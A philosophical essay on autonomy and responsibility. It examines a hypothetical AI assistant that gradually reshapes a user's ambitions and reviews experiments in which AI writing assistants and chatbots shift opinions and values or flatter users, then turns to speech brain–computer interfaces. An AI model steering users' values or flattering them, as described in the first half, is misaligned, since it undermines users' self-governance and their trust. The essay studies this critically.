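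The comparison with arithmetic also shows what could go wrong. Someone who believes that seven times eight is fifty-four will get the same wrong total however often he adds up the column. In November, Owen repeatedly asks himself whether the channel is worthwhile, and each time he says yes. But he is checking his ambition against standards that changed through the same conversations as the ambition did, so his repeated yes is weak evidence that he is right or that the answer is independently his.

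Frankfurt's last answer, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), was that a person identifies with a desire when he is satisfied with it, meaning that he has no inclination to change his condition. Because satisfaction is only the absence of such an inclination, it needs no further attitude behind it, and the regress stops. Frankfurt added that this absence must arise from the person's appreciation of his own state of mind, without anyone managing it. He was mainly ruling out people who talk themselves into contentment. If the condition also rules out contentment that someone else has arranged, then the account depends on how Owen came to be satisfied with his desires as well as on how they fit together.

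### Beth and Professor Plum

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele describes two philosophers who come to have the same values in different ways. Ann works extremely hard because, over many years of reflection, she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too and publishes less. Their dean hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth wakes up with Ann's priorities, examines them, and endorses them wholeheartedly.

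Ann and Beth now do equally well on any test of present structure. Mele holds that only Ann governs herself in her work. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's past. Owen's counterparts to Ann are teachers who came to value a large audience after twenty years of performing and teaching.

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation for a different purpose. He wants to show that nobody is morally responsible for a decision if causes beyond that person's control determined it. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out the argument. In all four of its cases, Professor Plum decides to murder Ms. White for selfish reasons:

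1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts deliberating. This makes him reason more selfishly and guarantees that he will decide on murder. Without it, he would not have killed her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene later.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously, with the same result.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

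Plum meets the main conditions that philosophers have offered for responsibility in a determined world. His act flows from his character, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, his reasoning responds to a range of reasons, and he can understand and apply moral reasons. Pereboom expects readers to say that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He argues that no difference between neighbouring cases is large enough to change the answer, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. He adds that other people's plans make no difference, because Plum would be no more responsible if the manipulation came from a machine that had come into existence by chance.

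Owen's year lies somewhere between the second and third cases. No one presses a button, but a single system influences him steadily, much as Plum's community did. The argument is about responsibility, and one could hold Owen responsible for dropping the orchestra while doubting that his new ambition is really his. But it creates the same difficulty for autonomy, because anyone who says that the assistant has taken over Owen's ambitions must explain how its influence differs from the ordinary causes that shape everyone's.

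### Accepting that manipulated people can be responsible

Buckareff distinguishes hard-line from soft-line replies to such arguments. Hard-liners accept that the manipulated person is like anyone else and conclude that he is free and responsible. Soft-liners look for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes.

Michael McKenna gave the best-known hard-line reply in 2008. He takes Pereboom's cases in reverse, starting with an ordinary person in a determined world. It is at least an open question whether that person is responsible, and if no difference between the cases matters, it must also be an open question whether Plum is responsible in the button case. Readers' reactions to the button case are not firm enough to settle the question, especially when they remember how much of Plum's ordinary thinking remains.

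Frankfurt took the hard line more bluntly. In a 2002 reply to Fischer, he wrote that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that this person would then be responsible for what he did with it, since circumstances outside our control shape us all. In the 1970s he had already set such cases apart from those in which the manipulator keeps adjusting his victim from moment to moment, making him something like a puppet. This distinction suggests that if Owen's enthusiasm for the channel lasted through a month without the assistant, Frankfurt would count it as Owen's own. If it faded within days unless the assistant renewed it, there would be little reason to credit Owen with a settled ambition.

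The hard line has some support in the wider literature on manipulation. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) cites Robert Noggle, who describes cases in which manipulation may increase a person's autonomy. For example, a man might trick his brother into visiting a clinic that helps him stop gambling, and leave him more in charge of his life than before. The paper also cites Sarah Buss, who denies that manipulation deprives its victims of their authority over themselves.

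Hard-liners can still say that someone wronged Owen. If the company had steered him on purpose to earn a commission on his lessons, it would have used him for its own ends, whether or not his ambition is now his own. But hard-liners must accept that his December decisions are his own. They must also accept that Beth's decisions are her own, even though her old values disappeared overnight without her consent. That is hard to accept about Beth but much easier to accept about Owen, who spent months thinking.

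### When someone else's plan runs through the act

Buckareff's soft-line reply is that in Pereboom's first case Plum doesn't act at all. On the standard theory, a movement or a decision counts as an intentional action only if the person's own mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson used an example to show why the phrase "in the right way" is needed. A climber wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope, and realises that he could loosen his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that would satisfy his desire, but he has not dropped the man intentionally.

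In another kind of deviant chain, the route from intention to movement passes through a second agent. Christopher Peacocke imagined a neurophysiologist who reads someone's intentions and decides to produce the matching nerve impulses. The person's body does what he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist chose to go along. Buckareff argues that the button creates the same structure inside Plum's decision, because the neuroscientists ensure its outcome. Ordinary causes don't break the chain in this way because they have no intentions, but a device can, even if it isn't an agent, since it can carry out its designer's intentions.

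This last point does not extend to the assistant, because Owen's case differs from Plum's in ways that matter to the argument. The neuroscientists can guarantee what Plum decides, whereas the assistant only makes some conclusions more likely. It also works through Owen's understanding of what it tells him. When he records a lesson in December, nothing intervenes between his intention and his act. Buckareff limits the argument to direct manipulation, and by that argument Owen remains an agent throughout.

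Buckareff cites other philosophers who offer a similar reply for indirect manipulation. They hold that the manipulator's intentions still control what the victim does, so the victim carries out someone else's plan. This would apply to Owen if the company had set out to turn music teachers into sellers of video lessons, but not if the change were a side effect of training the assistant on ratings.

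Yet Owen could have had the same conversations in both versions. If this reply is right, whether his ambition is his own could depend on an email in the company's files that had no effect on anything the assistant told him. The email matters a great deal to whether the company exploited him, but it is harder to see why it should matter to whether he governs himself. Pereboom's example of a machine without a designer illustrates this difficulty.

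### Conditions on how a value arose

According to historical accounts, the difference lies in the process that produced the value, whether or not anyone planned that process. Fischer and Ravizza include a historical condition in their theory of responsibility, but Mele and Christman developed the versions that apply most directly to values.

According to Mele, the problem in Beth's case is that the brainwashing bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, including her capacities to assess a value, strengthen or weaken it over time, and reject it. Her new values are also "practically unsheddable", meaning she can't get rid of them in anything like her present circumstances, and she didn't arrange any of this herself. Mele's condition only rules out values imposed in this way, so a person doesn't need to have built her values through reflection.

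Owen did use those capacities. He objected to the assistant's suggestions, thought them over and could have rejected them. But the assistant influenced which considerations he saw. In a year of conversations he read hundreds in favour of the channel and a few dozen in favour of the orchestra, and he didn't know how unequal the numbers were. His ability to assess reasons was working normally, but on a biased sample. On Mele's condition, Owen is probably autonomous, because the assistant gave him reasons to assess rather than bypassing his capacities, and he could still shed the result. The condition was designed for cases of brainwashing, and it is too coarse to account for a gradual bias in what someone considers.

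In his later account, *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman asks whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on how she came to have it. To be alienated, she would have to both feel and judge that the value can't form part of an acceptable story of her life. Her reflection must be sustained, undistorted and carried out in a variety of conditions, and she needs an adequate description of how she came to have the value.

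To apply this to Owen, someone could show him the whole year's conversations, with a record of how often and how warmly the assistant discussed each plan. He might be appalled and feel that he had mistaken someone else's ambition for his own, or he might shrug and say he is grateful for the push. On Christman's account, the first reaction would mean that the ambition isn't his, and the second would mean that it is, provided nothing was distorting his reflection.

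Much depends on the proviso. By December the assistant has helped Owen arrive at a story in which he was timid and then grew up. If he judges his history by that story, he will almost certainly approve of it. Letting his January self judge instead would go too far, because it would give people's earlier selves a veto over every later change of mind. Christman's demand for varied conditions offers a middle course. Owen could spend some weeks without the assistant, talk to the colleagues who had wanted to join the orchestra, and then read the record. This wouldn't guarantee an undistorted answer, but it would test his ambition against something the assistant had not influenced. Of the replies to manipulation, this one gives the most useful guidance about Owen, because it identifies what he would need to find out and leaves the answer open.

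### A teacher, a friend and an advertiser

Other people change what we want all the time, and often we are glad of it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates an outside influence that leaves autonomy intact with someone who wonders whether it is raining, looks, and sees that it is. For influence by other minds, it contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic philosophy, which aims first at wisdom.

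A good teacher is closer to Socrates. She may intend to change what her pupils value far more than Owen's assistant did, and she may succeed more completely. But she also teaches them to argue and introduces them to authors who disagree with her, which makes them better able to reject what she taught. If Owen had become better over the year at noticing what the assistant left out, its influence would have been like hers. Instead, he became more inclined to judge his plans in the assistant's terms.

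A friend may influence Owen without giving him reasons, through her enthusiasm or by taking him to concerts. But he knows her well enough to allow for her enthusiasms, she cares how his life goes, and he can influence her in return. Advertisers don't care about him, but he knows what they want and sees advertisements for rival products. An assistant can have a friend's warmth and an advertiser's interest in keeping him as a customer, without the features that normally help people judge how much weight to give each. It may also be more persuasive than either, since AI has out-persuaded expert humans in written conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

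In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that how an AI should behave depends on its role. Changing the subject when a lonely user says he is depressed seems wrong for a mental health app but may be reasonable for a maths tutor. They also note that relationships with AI are layered, because the company providing the system shapes the exchange without taking part in it. Owen engaged a planning assistant. Helping him decide what to do on a Tuesday evening falls within that role, but revising his view of what makes a life worthwhile does not, and he asked for that only after his ambitions had shifted.

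No assistant can leave its user's desires completely alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, and notes that public health campaigns deliberately try to change preferences such as the desire to smoke. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) asks whether an assistant should preserve its user's existing preferences or encourage "legitimate preference alteration", and what would count as legitimate. Preserving existing preferences isn't neutral either, because the same policy that would have protected Owen's orchestra would also protect a gambler's love of betting.

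*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to measure legitimacy by comparing how people's attitudes change after talking to an AI model with how participants' attitudes changed in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public learned about an issue and discussed it together. Similar changes are some evidence that the AI helped people think rather than steering them. The comparison would be harder to make for ambitions, because nobody knows how Owen's plans would have changed after a year of good conversations with people.

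### How far AI has shifted opinions and values in experiments

No experiment has followed anyone through a year like Owen's, but several have tested parts of it. The earliest large one, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), studied opinions. It asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others wrote with GPT-3, an early language model that offered to continue the text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed it to argue for one side.

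People who had the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% said it is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on survey answers was small in both directions, at 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without the assistant's help, so they were not simply letting it write for them. Few noticed the slant, and even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

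*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the assistant's words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Unlike the earlier work, the second experiment recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote, so it could show that individuals' opinions had shifted.

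The researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to Christman's test, because people learned something about where their opinion had come from and kept it. But Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that most participants denied the assistant had influenced them, and that about three-quarters of those who used it called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A person who doesn't believe the true account of how she came to hold an opinion hasn't yet reflected on it in Christman's sense, so keeping it doesn't show that she isn't alienated from it or that it is her own. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

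Moral judgements can shift too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to push them towards strictness if their rating was low and towards leniency if it was high. When the chatbot pushed for strictness, the average rating on the nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it pushed for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Ratings hardly changed for acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot, which kept to non-moral topics.

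Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect grew over the two weeks, but they found no significant difference between the immediate and later ratings. The persuasive chatbot also moved ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer a second time, but Teng and colleagues ruled out this explanation after additional analyses. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, from which Teng and colleagues infer that people didn't notice the persuasion. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody asked participants directly whether they had noticed it.

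Owen's assistant had no instructions to persuade him, so the experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is closer to his situation. In it, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, most participants first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The rest read a fixed set of considerations produced by the same models. Everyone then filled in a standard questionnaire about what matters to them in life.

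With all three models, participants who talked with the AI gave more weight to personal goals relative to social ones than the control group did, mainly to achievement and power. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, which is fairly large for ten minutes with a system designed not to steer. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants tackled without AI. The effect in Hong Kong lasted, perhaps because of the instructions to persuade, or because Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, so people could remember their earlier verdicts.

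These results make the first half of Owen's story more plausible, but they provide little evidence about the second half. An opinion about school tests isn't a desire, and a ranking of values on a questionnaire doesn't show which desires someone wants to be moved by. A person may rate achievement highly and wish she didn't. None of these experiments measured whether participants were glad to have the attitudes they reported, so none can distinguish Owen in June from Owen in December. To do that, researchers would have to ask about both orders of desire, repeat the questions over many months, and compare people who use an assistant with people who don't.

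Longer studies have begun, though on narrower subjects. *Talk2AI* (2026) collected more than 30,000 turns of conversation from people who each discussed one topic, such as climate change or anxiety about mathematics, with the same AI model over four weeks. It criticises earlier research for measuring opinions only once, right after a single conversation.

The encouragement Owen received may matter less than it seems. The Transmitter reports a study in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did, and users trusted the flattering answers more. But *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studied spoken conversations, found that almost all the AI's behaviour was sycophantic to some degree, and that this affected how people experienced the conversation but not whether they changed their minds. If that holds more widely, flattery might explain why Owen kept coming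 back, and the choice of what to discuss might explain why he changed his mind.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million everyday conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Two of the four researchers were from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Severe cases involving value judgements, in which users systematically handed their moral judgement over to the AI, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Across moderate and severe cases, users typically asked for verdicts on their partners, relatives or own behaviour, and they rarely disputed the answers.

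In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements received a larger share of positive ratings than average. This supports the idea that training on ratings could produce an assistant like Owen's, but the support is limited. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and selecting the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering responses much more or less common.

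Sharma and colleagues found signs that conversations had actually distorted users' beliefs in 0.048% of the main sample, and their actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then complained that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such cases for value judgements, but they warn against reading this as good news. Their method detects a distorted value only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose standards have changed along with his ambitions has nothing to complain about, so the method would find no sign of distortion in a year of Owen's conversations.

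## A speech implant that turns brain signals into words

Owen's assistant influenced what he wanted, whereas a speech neuroprosthesis helps a person who already wants to say something but can't make the sounds. It is a kind of brain–computer interface, a device that lets people control a machine with brain signals, and its software turns those signals into words. The user decides to speak, but the software helps choose the words, so it can produce a sentence the user never exactly formed.

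### From brain signals to a sentence

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (Cassella, 2026) identifies him as Casey Harrell. In 2023, when he was 45 and few people could understand his speech, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements.

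When Harrell tries to speak, the electrodes pick up the activity of nearby nerve cells. Every 80 milliseconds, a decoder, a neural network trained on his earlier sentences, estimates the probability that he is trying to make each of 39 English speech sounds. A language model, which has learned which words tend to follow others, then searches a 125,000-word vocabulary for the most likely sequence. Words appear on a screen as he goes. When he finishes, more powerful language models revise the whole sentence and can change words already shown. He can then correct the text, rate its accuracy and have a synthetic version of his old voice read it aloud.

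In tests where he copied sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. At home, with no researchers present for most of the period, he produced 183,060 sentences in less than two years, averaging 56 words a minute. That is slower than natural conversation, which runs at about 160 words a minute according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, but much faster than the 6 or 7 he managed with his earlier methods, a head-controlled mouse and people who had learned to interpret his speech.

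At home, Harrell rated 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct at the first attempt. He corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct without correcting them. The remaining 7.7%, about 14,000 sentences, were wrong. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so at 99.2% word accuracy, more than nine in ten would have no mistakes if errors fell on words at random. The home figures are lower partly because they include earlier decoders, and partly because he came to prefer mouthing words silently, which is faster and less tiring but harder to decode.

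Other devices are following. In September 2026 the company Paradromics announced that the first person with its fully implanted device had used it to talk to her grandchildren on the phone, in words she chose herself.

Trying to speak is hard work for people with paralysis, so researchers have also tried to decode inner speech, the words a person only imagines saying. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine saying given sentences and decoded them in real time. Depending on the participant, the system got 14% to 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 26% to 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

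### Where the machine chooses the words

In a hypothetical case, Ines has an implant like Harrell's. A friend invites her to lunch on Friday, and she tries to say "I can't come". The two sentences the system rates most likely differ by a single sound. The table uses invented numbers to show how the system might choose between them.

| | "I can come" | "I can't come" |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with her brain signals | 0.40 | 0.60 |
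| Likelihood according to the language model | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The two multiplied | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Her brain signals favour the refusal, but people accept invitations more often than they decline them, so the language model leads the system to print "I can come". The language model usually helps. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a Mandarin decoder got 61.5% of characters right from brain signals alone and 73.1% with a simple language model. But a language model can make a mistake read like a normal sentence. Harrell's device once printed "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he rated as mostly correct.

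Ines knew which word she wanted, but speakers often don't. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, point out that someone reaching for a cup has a clear goal, whereas someone starting a sentence may have only a "hazy" intention, such as to agree with a friend, and finds the words while speaking. If Ines had only a hazy intention to agree, and the software printed "absolutely" when "I suppose so" fitted her signals equally well, there might be no fact about which she meant. After reading "absolutely", she might even conclude that it was what she had wanted to say.

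*Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* adopts Mele's requirement that an intention accurately represent the movement it produces. For speech, this would be too strict if it meant having every word in mind beforehand, because people don't do that in much of ordinary conversation.

Maslen and Rainey expected continuous speech devices to have no drafting stage, unlike text messages, which people can check before sending. Harrell's device does have one, because it speaks a sentence aloud only when he asks it to, but anyone who can see the screen can read the draft.

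A device might also output something the user never meant to say. Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, imagines someone at a long conference talk who thinks "when will this end?" and hears the device say it aloud. Some evidence suggests this could happen. Kunz and colleagues found that decoders trained only on attempted speech could pick up inner speech better than chance, although nobody could decode whole intelligible sentences from free thinking. Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don't put words in my mouth*, report that hearing speech can set off a device by mistake.

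Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked well on recorded data. They also built an inner-speech system that stayed locked until the user thought of a keyword, which it detected with 98.75% accuracy.

### Guidance control

When a sentence comes partly from a person and partly from software, judging the person's responsibility for it requires deciding whether the process that produced it was her own. Fischer and Ravizza argue in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that a person is responsible for an act only if she has guidance control over it, which means that the act comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the act, such as deliberation or habit.

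Moderate reasons-responsiveness has two parts. The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons, meaning that a person acting from it recognises reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. Someone who would cancel a boat trip because of drizzle but not because of a hurricane shows no such pattern. The mechanism must also be at least weakly reactive, meaning that in some possible situation the same mechanism leads the person to do otherwise because there is a sufficient reason to.

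Fischer and Ravizza require less reactivity than receptivity because people who see what they should do and don't do it are often still to blame. They argue that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Mele objected with the case of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man is weakly reactive, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing his daughter's wedding.

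The mechanism becomes a person's own when she takes responsibility for it, which requires three things:

1. She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, so that what she chooses makes a difference in the world.
2. She accepts that other people may fairly resent her, thank her or blame her for what she does from this mechanism.
3. She bases these views of herself on the evidence, in an appropriate way.

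Most people come to meet these conditions as children, when their parents praise and scold them. Taking responsibility therefore consists more of lasting beliefs than of a single declaration, and people take responsibility for a kind of mechanism rather than for each act separately.

### The brain, the decoder or the pair

Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for telling one mechanism from another. They rely on judgement about cases, and Ines's case allows at least three answers.

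If the mechanism is her own deliberation, it responds to reasons as well as anyone's, and the device does the job of her vocal cords. A wrong word is then like a slip of the tongue. This account fits the sentences that come out as she intended, but not "I can come", where the software's bias toward common phrases determined what she appeared to say.

The decoder and language model can't be the whole mechanism either, because they respond to brain signals and to how often words occur together. They might print the same acceptance whether or not Ines was free on Friday.

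Rainey applies the theory to the user and the device together. He admits that Fischer and Ravizza meant a way of reasoning, not a piece of equipment, but he thinks that a user who trains with an implant can come to own it as part of how she communicates. This is the best answer for sentences that the software has helped to compose. It also means that one device can involve two different mechanisms. When Ines has time to read the screen, her checking is part of the mechanism, and she would put the missing "t" back. If the device speaks before she can check, the mechanism responds less well to her reasons.

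Rainey also argues that speech requires regulative control, the power to prevent an outcome as well as cause it. He suggests giving the user a "first listen", so that she can veto a sentence before anyone else hears it. She should also be able to disown a sentence afterwards, or explain which meaning she intended. More expressive devices would reduce the need for explanations. In *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus*, software detected with 94% accuracy which words Harrell meant to say loudly.

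A veto is valuable because it makes the implant's words depend more closely on what the speaker wants to say. Fischer and Ravizza can accept this reason, even though Rainey's argument seems to conflict with Frankfurt's cases, which suggest that responsibility doesn't require the power to do otherwise.

How much the pair's success counts for Ines depends on what she contributes to it. In an illustration with invented numbers, she has a more advanced device whose language model can read her calendar and messages, and she is about to accept the invitation to lunch. There are ten variations of this case, each with a good reason to answer differently. In one her daughter is visiting, in another the restaurant has steps, and in a third the friend can't really afford it.

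| Mechanism | Variations in which the answer changes as it should |
|---|---|
| Ines and the device together | 9 of 10 |
| Ines's own contribution | 2 of 10 |
| Extra contribution of the device | 7 of 10 |

Together they easily count as moderately responsive. Judged only by her own contribution, Ines still passes the test of weak reactivity, which requires only one variation. But two in ten is hardly a regular pattern.

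It matters why she accounts for only two. Perhaps she noticed all nine reasons and tried to answer suitably each time, but her brain signals were clear enough only twice, and the language model worked out the rest. In that case the 2 measures the quality of the signal, not her judgement, and all nine answers express her reasons. Or perhaps she forgot her daughter's visit and tried to accept, and the device declined because of an entry in her calendar. Her answer is then sensible, but the device detected a reason for it that she had missed.

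Another test keeps the calendar the same and changes only what Ines wants. If she had grown tired of her friend and tried to decline, would the device have declined for her? If it would have accepted anyway because acceptance looked more plausible, the pair responds to reasons, but not to hers. Rainey similarly says that the reasons for speaking should be the speaker's own and not come from a model of how people generally talk.

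### Consent and software updates

When Ines signs a consent form, she permits surgeons to implant the device. She doesn't yet take responsibility for what it will say, because she has no evidence of how well it follows her. She gains that evidence over months of use. Once she has taken responsibility for speaking with the device, she doesn't need to do so again for every sentence or understand the software, just as other speakers don't need to understand their brains.

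But the decoder's software keeps changing. It learns during use from sentences Harrell has marked as correct, and on day 600 the researchers replaced its neural network with one of a different design. If every change created a new mechanism, he would have had to take responsibility again many times a day. If no change did, a user would still be responsible for everything the device said even if the manufacturer turned it from one that transcribes into one that edits.

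A better rule is that an update calls for taking responsibility afresh when it changes which of the user's reasons affect the words. The new network on day 600 did the same job more accurately, so it probably didn't change this. Harrell's device has a profanity filter that he can switch on and off. Suppose an update switched on a similar filter in Ines's device without her knowledge, so that her angry sentences came out mild. Little of the code would have changed, and the device might score just as well on copying tests, but Ines would need to take responsibility afresh because her anger would no longer reach the people she was talking to.

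The third condition explains why her earlier acceptance doesn't cover the filter. Her belief that she is the source of what the device says rests on thousands of sentences from before the update, which are poor evidence of what it does now. To accept the filter, she would need to know about it, try it out and be able to refuse it.

### An implanted belief, a refusal and a blank cheque

Suppose a surgeon implants in Ines the belief that she is the source of everything the device says and a fair target of blame for it. She would immediately meet the first two conditions. Fischer and Ravizza intended the third condition to rule this case out, and at first it does, because her belief comes from the surgeon and not from evidence. But after a year of using the device, she may have plenty of evidence for the belief and still hold it only because of the surgery. It is unclear whether she then holds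 it "in an appropriate way", because Fischer and Ravizza don't fully explain the phrase.

The opposite case, a user who refuses to take responsibility, is a practical concern. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* describes a German survey by Jennifer Schmid and colleagues, which found strong support for the view that people are responsible for what they do through brain–computer interfaces. In another study by the same researchers, users themselves apparently tended to deny responsibility, at least when an action failed or did harm.

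On Fischer and Ravizza's account, someone who has never taken responsibility for a mechanism isn't responsible for what comes from it. Ines can't use this to excuse an insult if she makes promises through the device, expects others to rely on them and enjoys being thanked for her kind remarks, because she then already sees herself as the source of what it says. She can't make an exception just for the remarks that hurt someone.

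On this account, a user who consistently refused both credit and blame would escape responsibility. That is hard to accept if she knows that her words follow her intentions. The third condition requires evidence from people who take responsibility but not from people who refuse it. The theory would be more convincing if the condition applied to both.

The theory may also assign ownership too easily. Ines might announce, "Whatever it says, count it as mine." If the device invents most of her sentences, the third condition rules this out, because the evidence shows that she isn't their source. But the device might serve her well for 100,000 sentences and then produce a cruel remark that she neither intended nor had time to stop. She owns the mechanism, so the theory seems to make the remark hers too. Rainey avoids this result by separating ownership of the device from ownership of the content.

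Maslen and Rainey propose a test for whether a user owns the content of a sentence. She owns it if, after reflecting on it and knowing that the device influenced it, she would endorse it as fitting her character or could give other reasons for endorsing it. She could therefore own a phrase that the device largely predicted, just as people say "you took the words out of my mouth", but she wouldn't own the cruel remark.

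This test is too lenient in one respect. If Ines loses her temper, tells her brother that she hates him and regrets it an hour later, she might sincerely deny that the sentence fits her character. But it was her statement when she made it, because she meant to say it and the device transmitted it correctly. Guidance control gives the better answer for words that she deliberately formed, while endorsement is most useful for words that the software added.

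### Answering for a wrong word

A person can be to blame for harm caused by a sentence that isn't hers, as with the income figure that Nadia sent unread. *When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) compares two men who each punch someone during an argument and then say they didn't intend to. Few people would believe Sam, who used his own arm. But Bob used a robotic arm that he controls by vividly imagining movements, so he may be telling the truth.

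They judge such cases by how far the user could control the device and foresee what it would do. Control is limited because these devices are hard to master, the brain states that trigger them can arise involuntarily, and the software partly determines the result. A more basic limit is that nobody knows exactly how brain activity differs between planning or imagining an action and starting it.

In *BCI-Mediated Behavior, Moral Luck, and Punishment*, Miller notes that a device may mistake a plan to act later for a command to act now. If Ines silently rehearsed a harsh speech for tomorrow's family dinner, the device might deliver it today, whereas a speaker without an implant would have a night to reconsider. In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller asks whether we can avoid concluding that such bad luck sometimes makes users deserve more blame than other people.

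The user knows that her control of the device is incomplete, so she can foresee errors and might be reckless to use it at all. Rainey and colleagues answer that it matters whether she needs it. Someone who depends on a brain-controlled wheelchair deserves more allowance for an accident than someone who rides in one for fun. Similarly, Ines has no other practical way to talk, so she deserves more patience than someone who uses an implant to avoid typing messages.

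In *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, Rathkopf (2024) recommends treating a brain-computer interface like any other complex tool. He argues that we can judge a user without finding out whether the device decoded her intention correctly. Suppose a nurse asks Ines whether she has taken her tablets. She tries to say "I haven't", the screen shows "I have", and she misses a dose. If we treat the implant as a tool, we would ask whether she looked at the screen, whether she knew that the device sometimes drops short negatives, and whether she had time to correct the error, and we would not need to reconstruct what her nerve cells were doing.

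Rainey and colleagues also compare these devices to complicated tools, so the two views will often agree. But Rainey and colleagues give more weight to the special limits on control. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reviews other writers who compare the user to a driver or a dog-owner, who is responsible for accidents she didn't intend.

These comparisons work well for harm but less well for the meaning of a sentence, because a car that drifts doesn't make a statement in its driver's name. If Ines saw the error and was too lazy to correct it, she is to blame for misleading the nurse. If she never looked at the screen, she may have been careless, but she didn't lie, because she never claimed to have taken the tablets.

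### Whether the device is a separate agent

Some philosophers think that adaptive devices, unlike ordinary tools, might be agents. *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) considers closed-loop devices, which read brain activity and adjust their own output without a doctor's intervention. It focuses on implants that stimulate the brain, some of which can alter mood, but part of its argument also applies to speech.

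Floridi and Sanders define an agent as a system that is autonomous, interactive and adaptive, and a moral agent as one whose actions also have moral consequences, whether or not it has a mind. A speech decoder that learns from its user and can misreport whether she took her medicine comes close to meeting this definition. Stricter accounts require consciousness or moral reasoning, and nobody has shown that a decoder has either.

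Tesink and colleagues care whether the device and its user are one agent or two because people usually hold rights over their minds against others and not against themselves. If the device is a separate moral agent, it may violate its user's rights by interfering with her mind, but if it forms a single agent with her, it arguably can't violate them.

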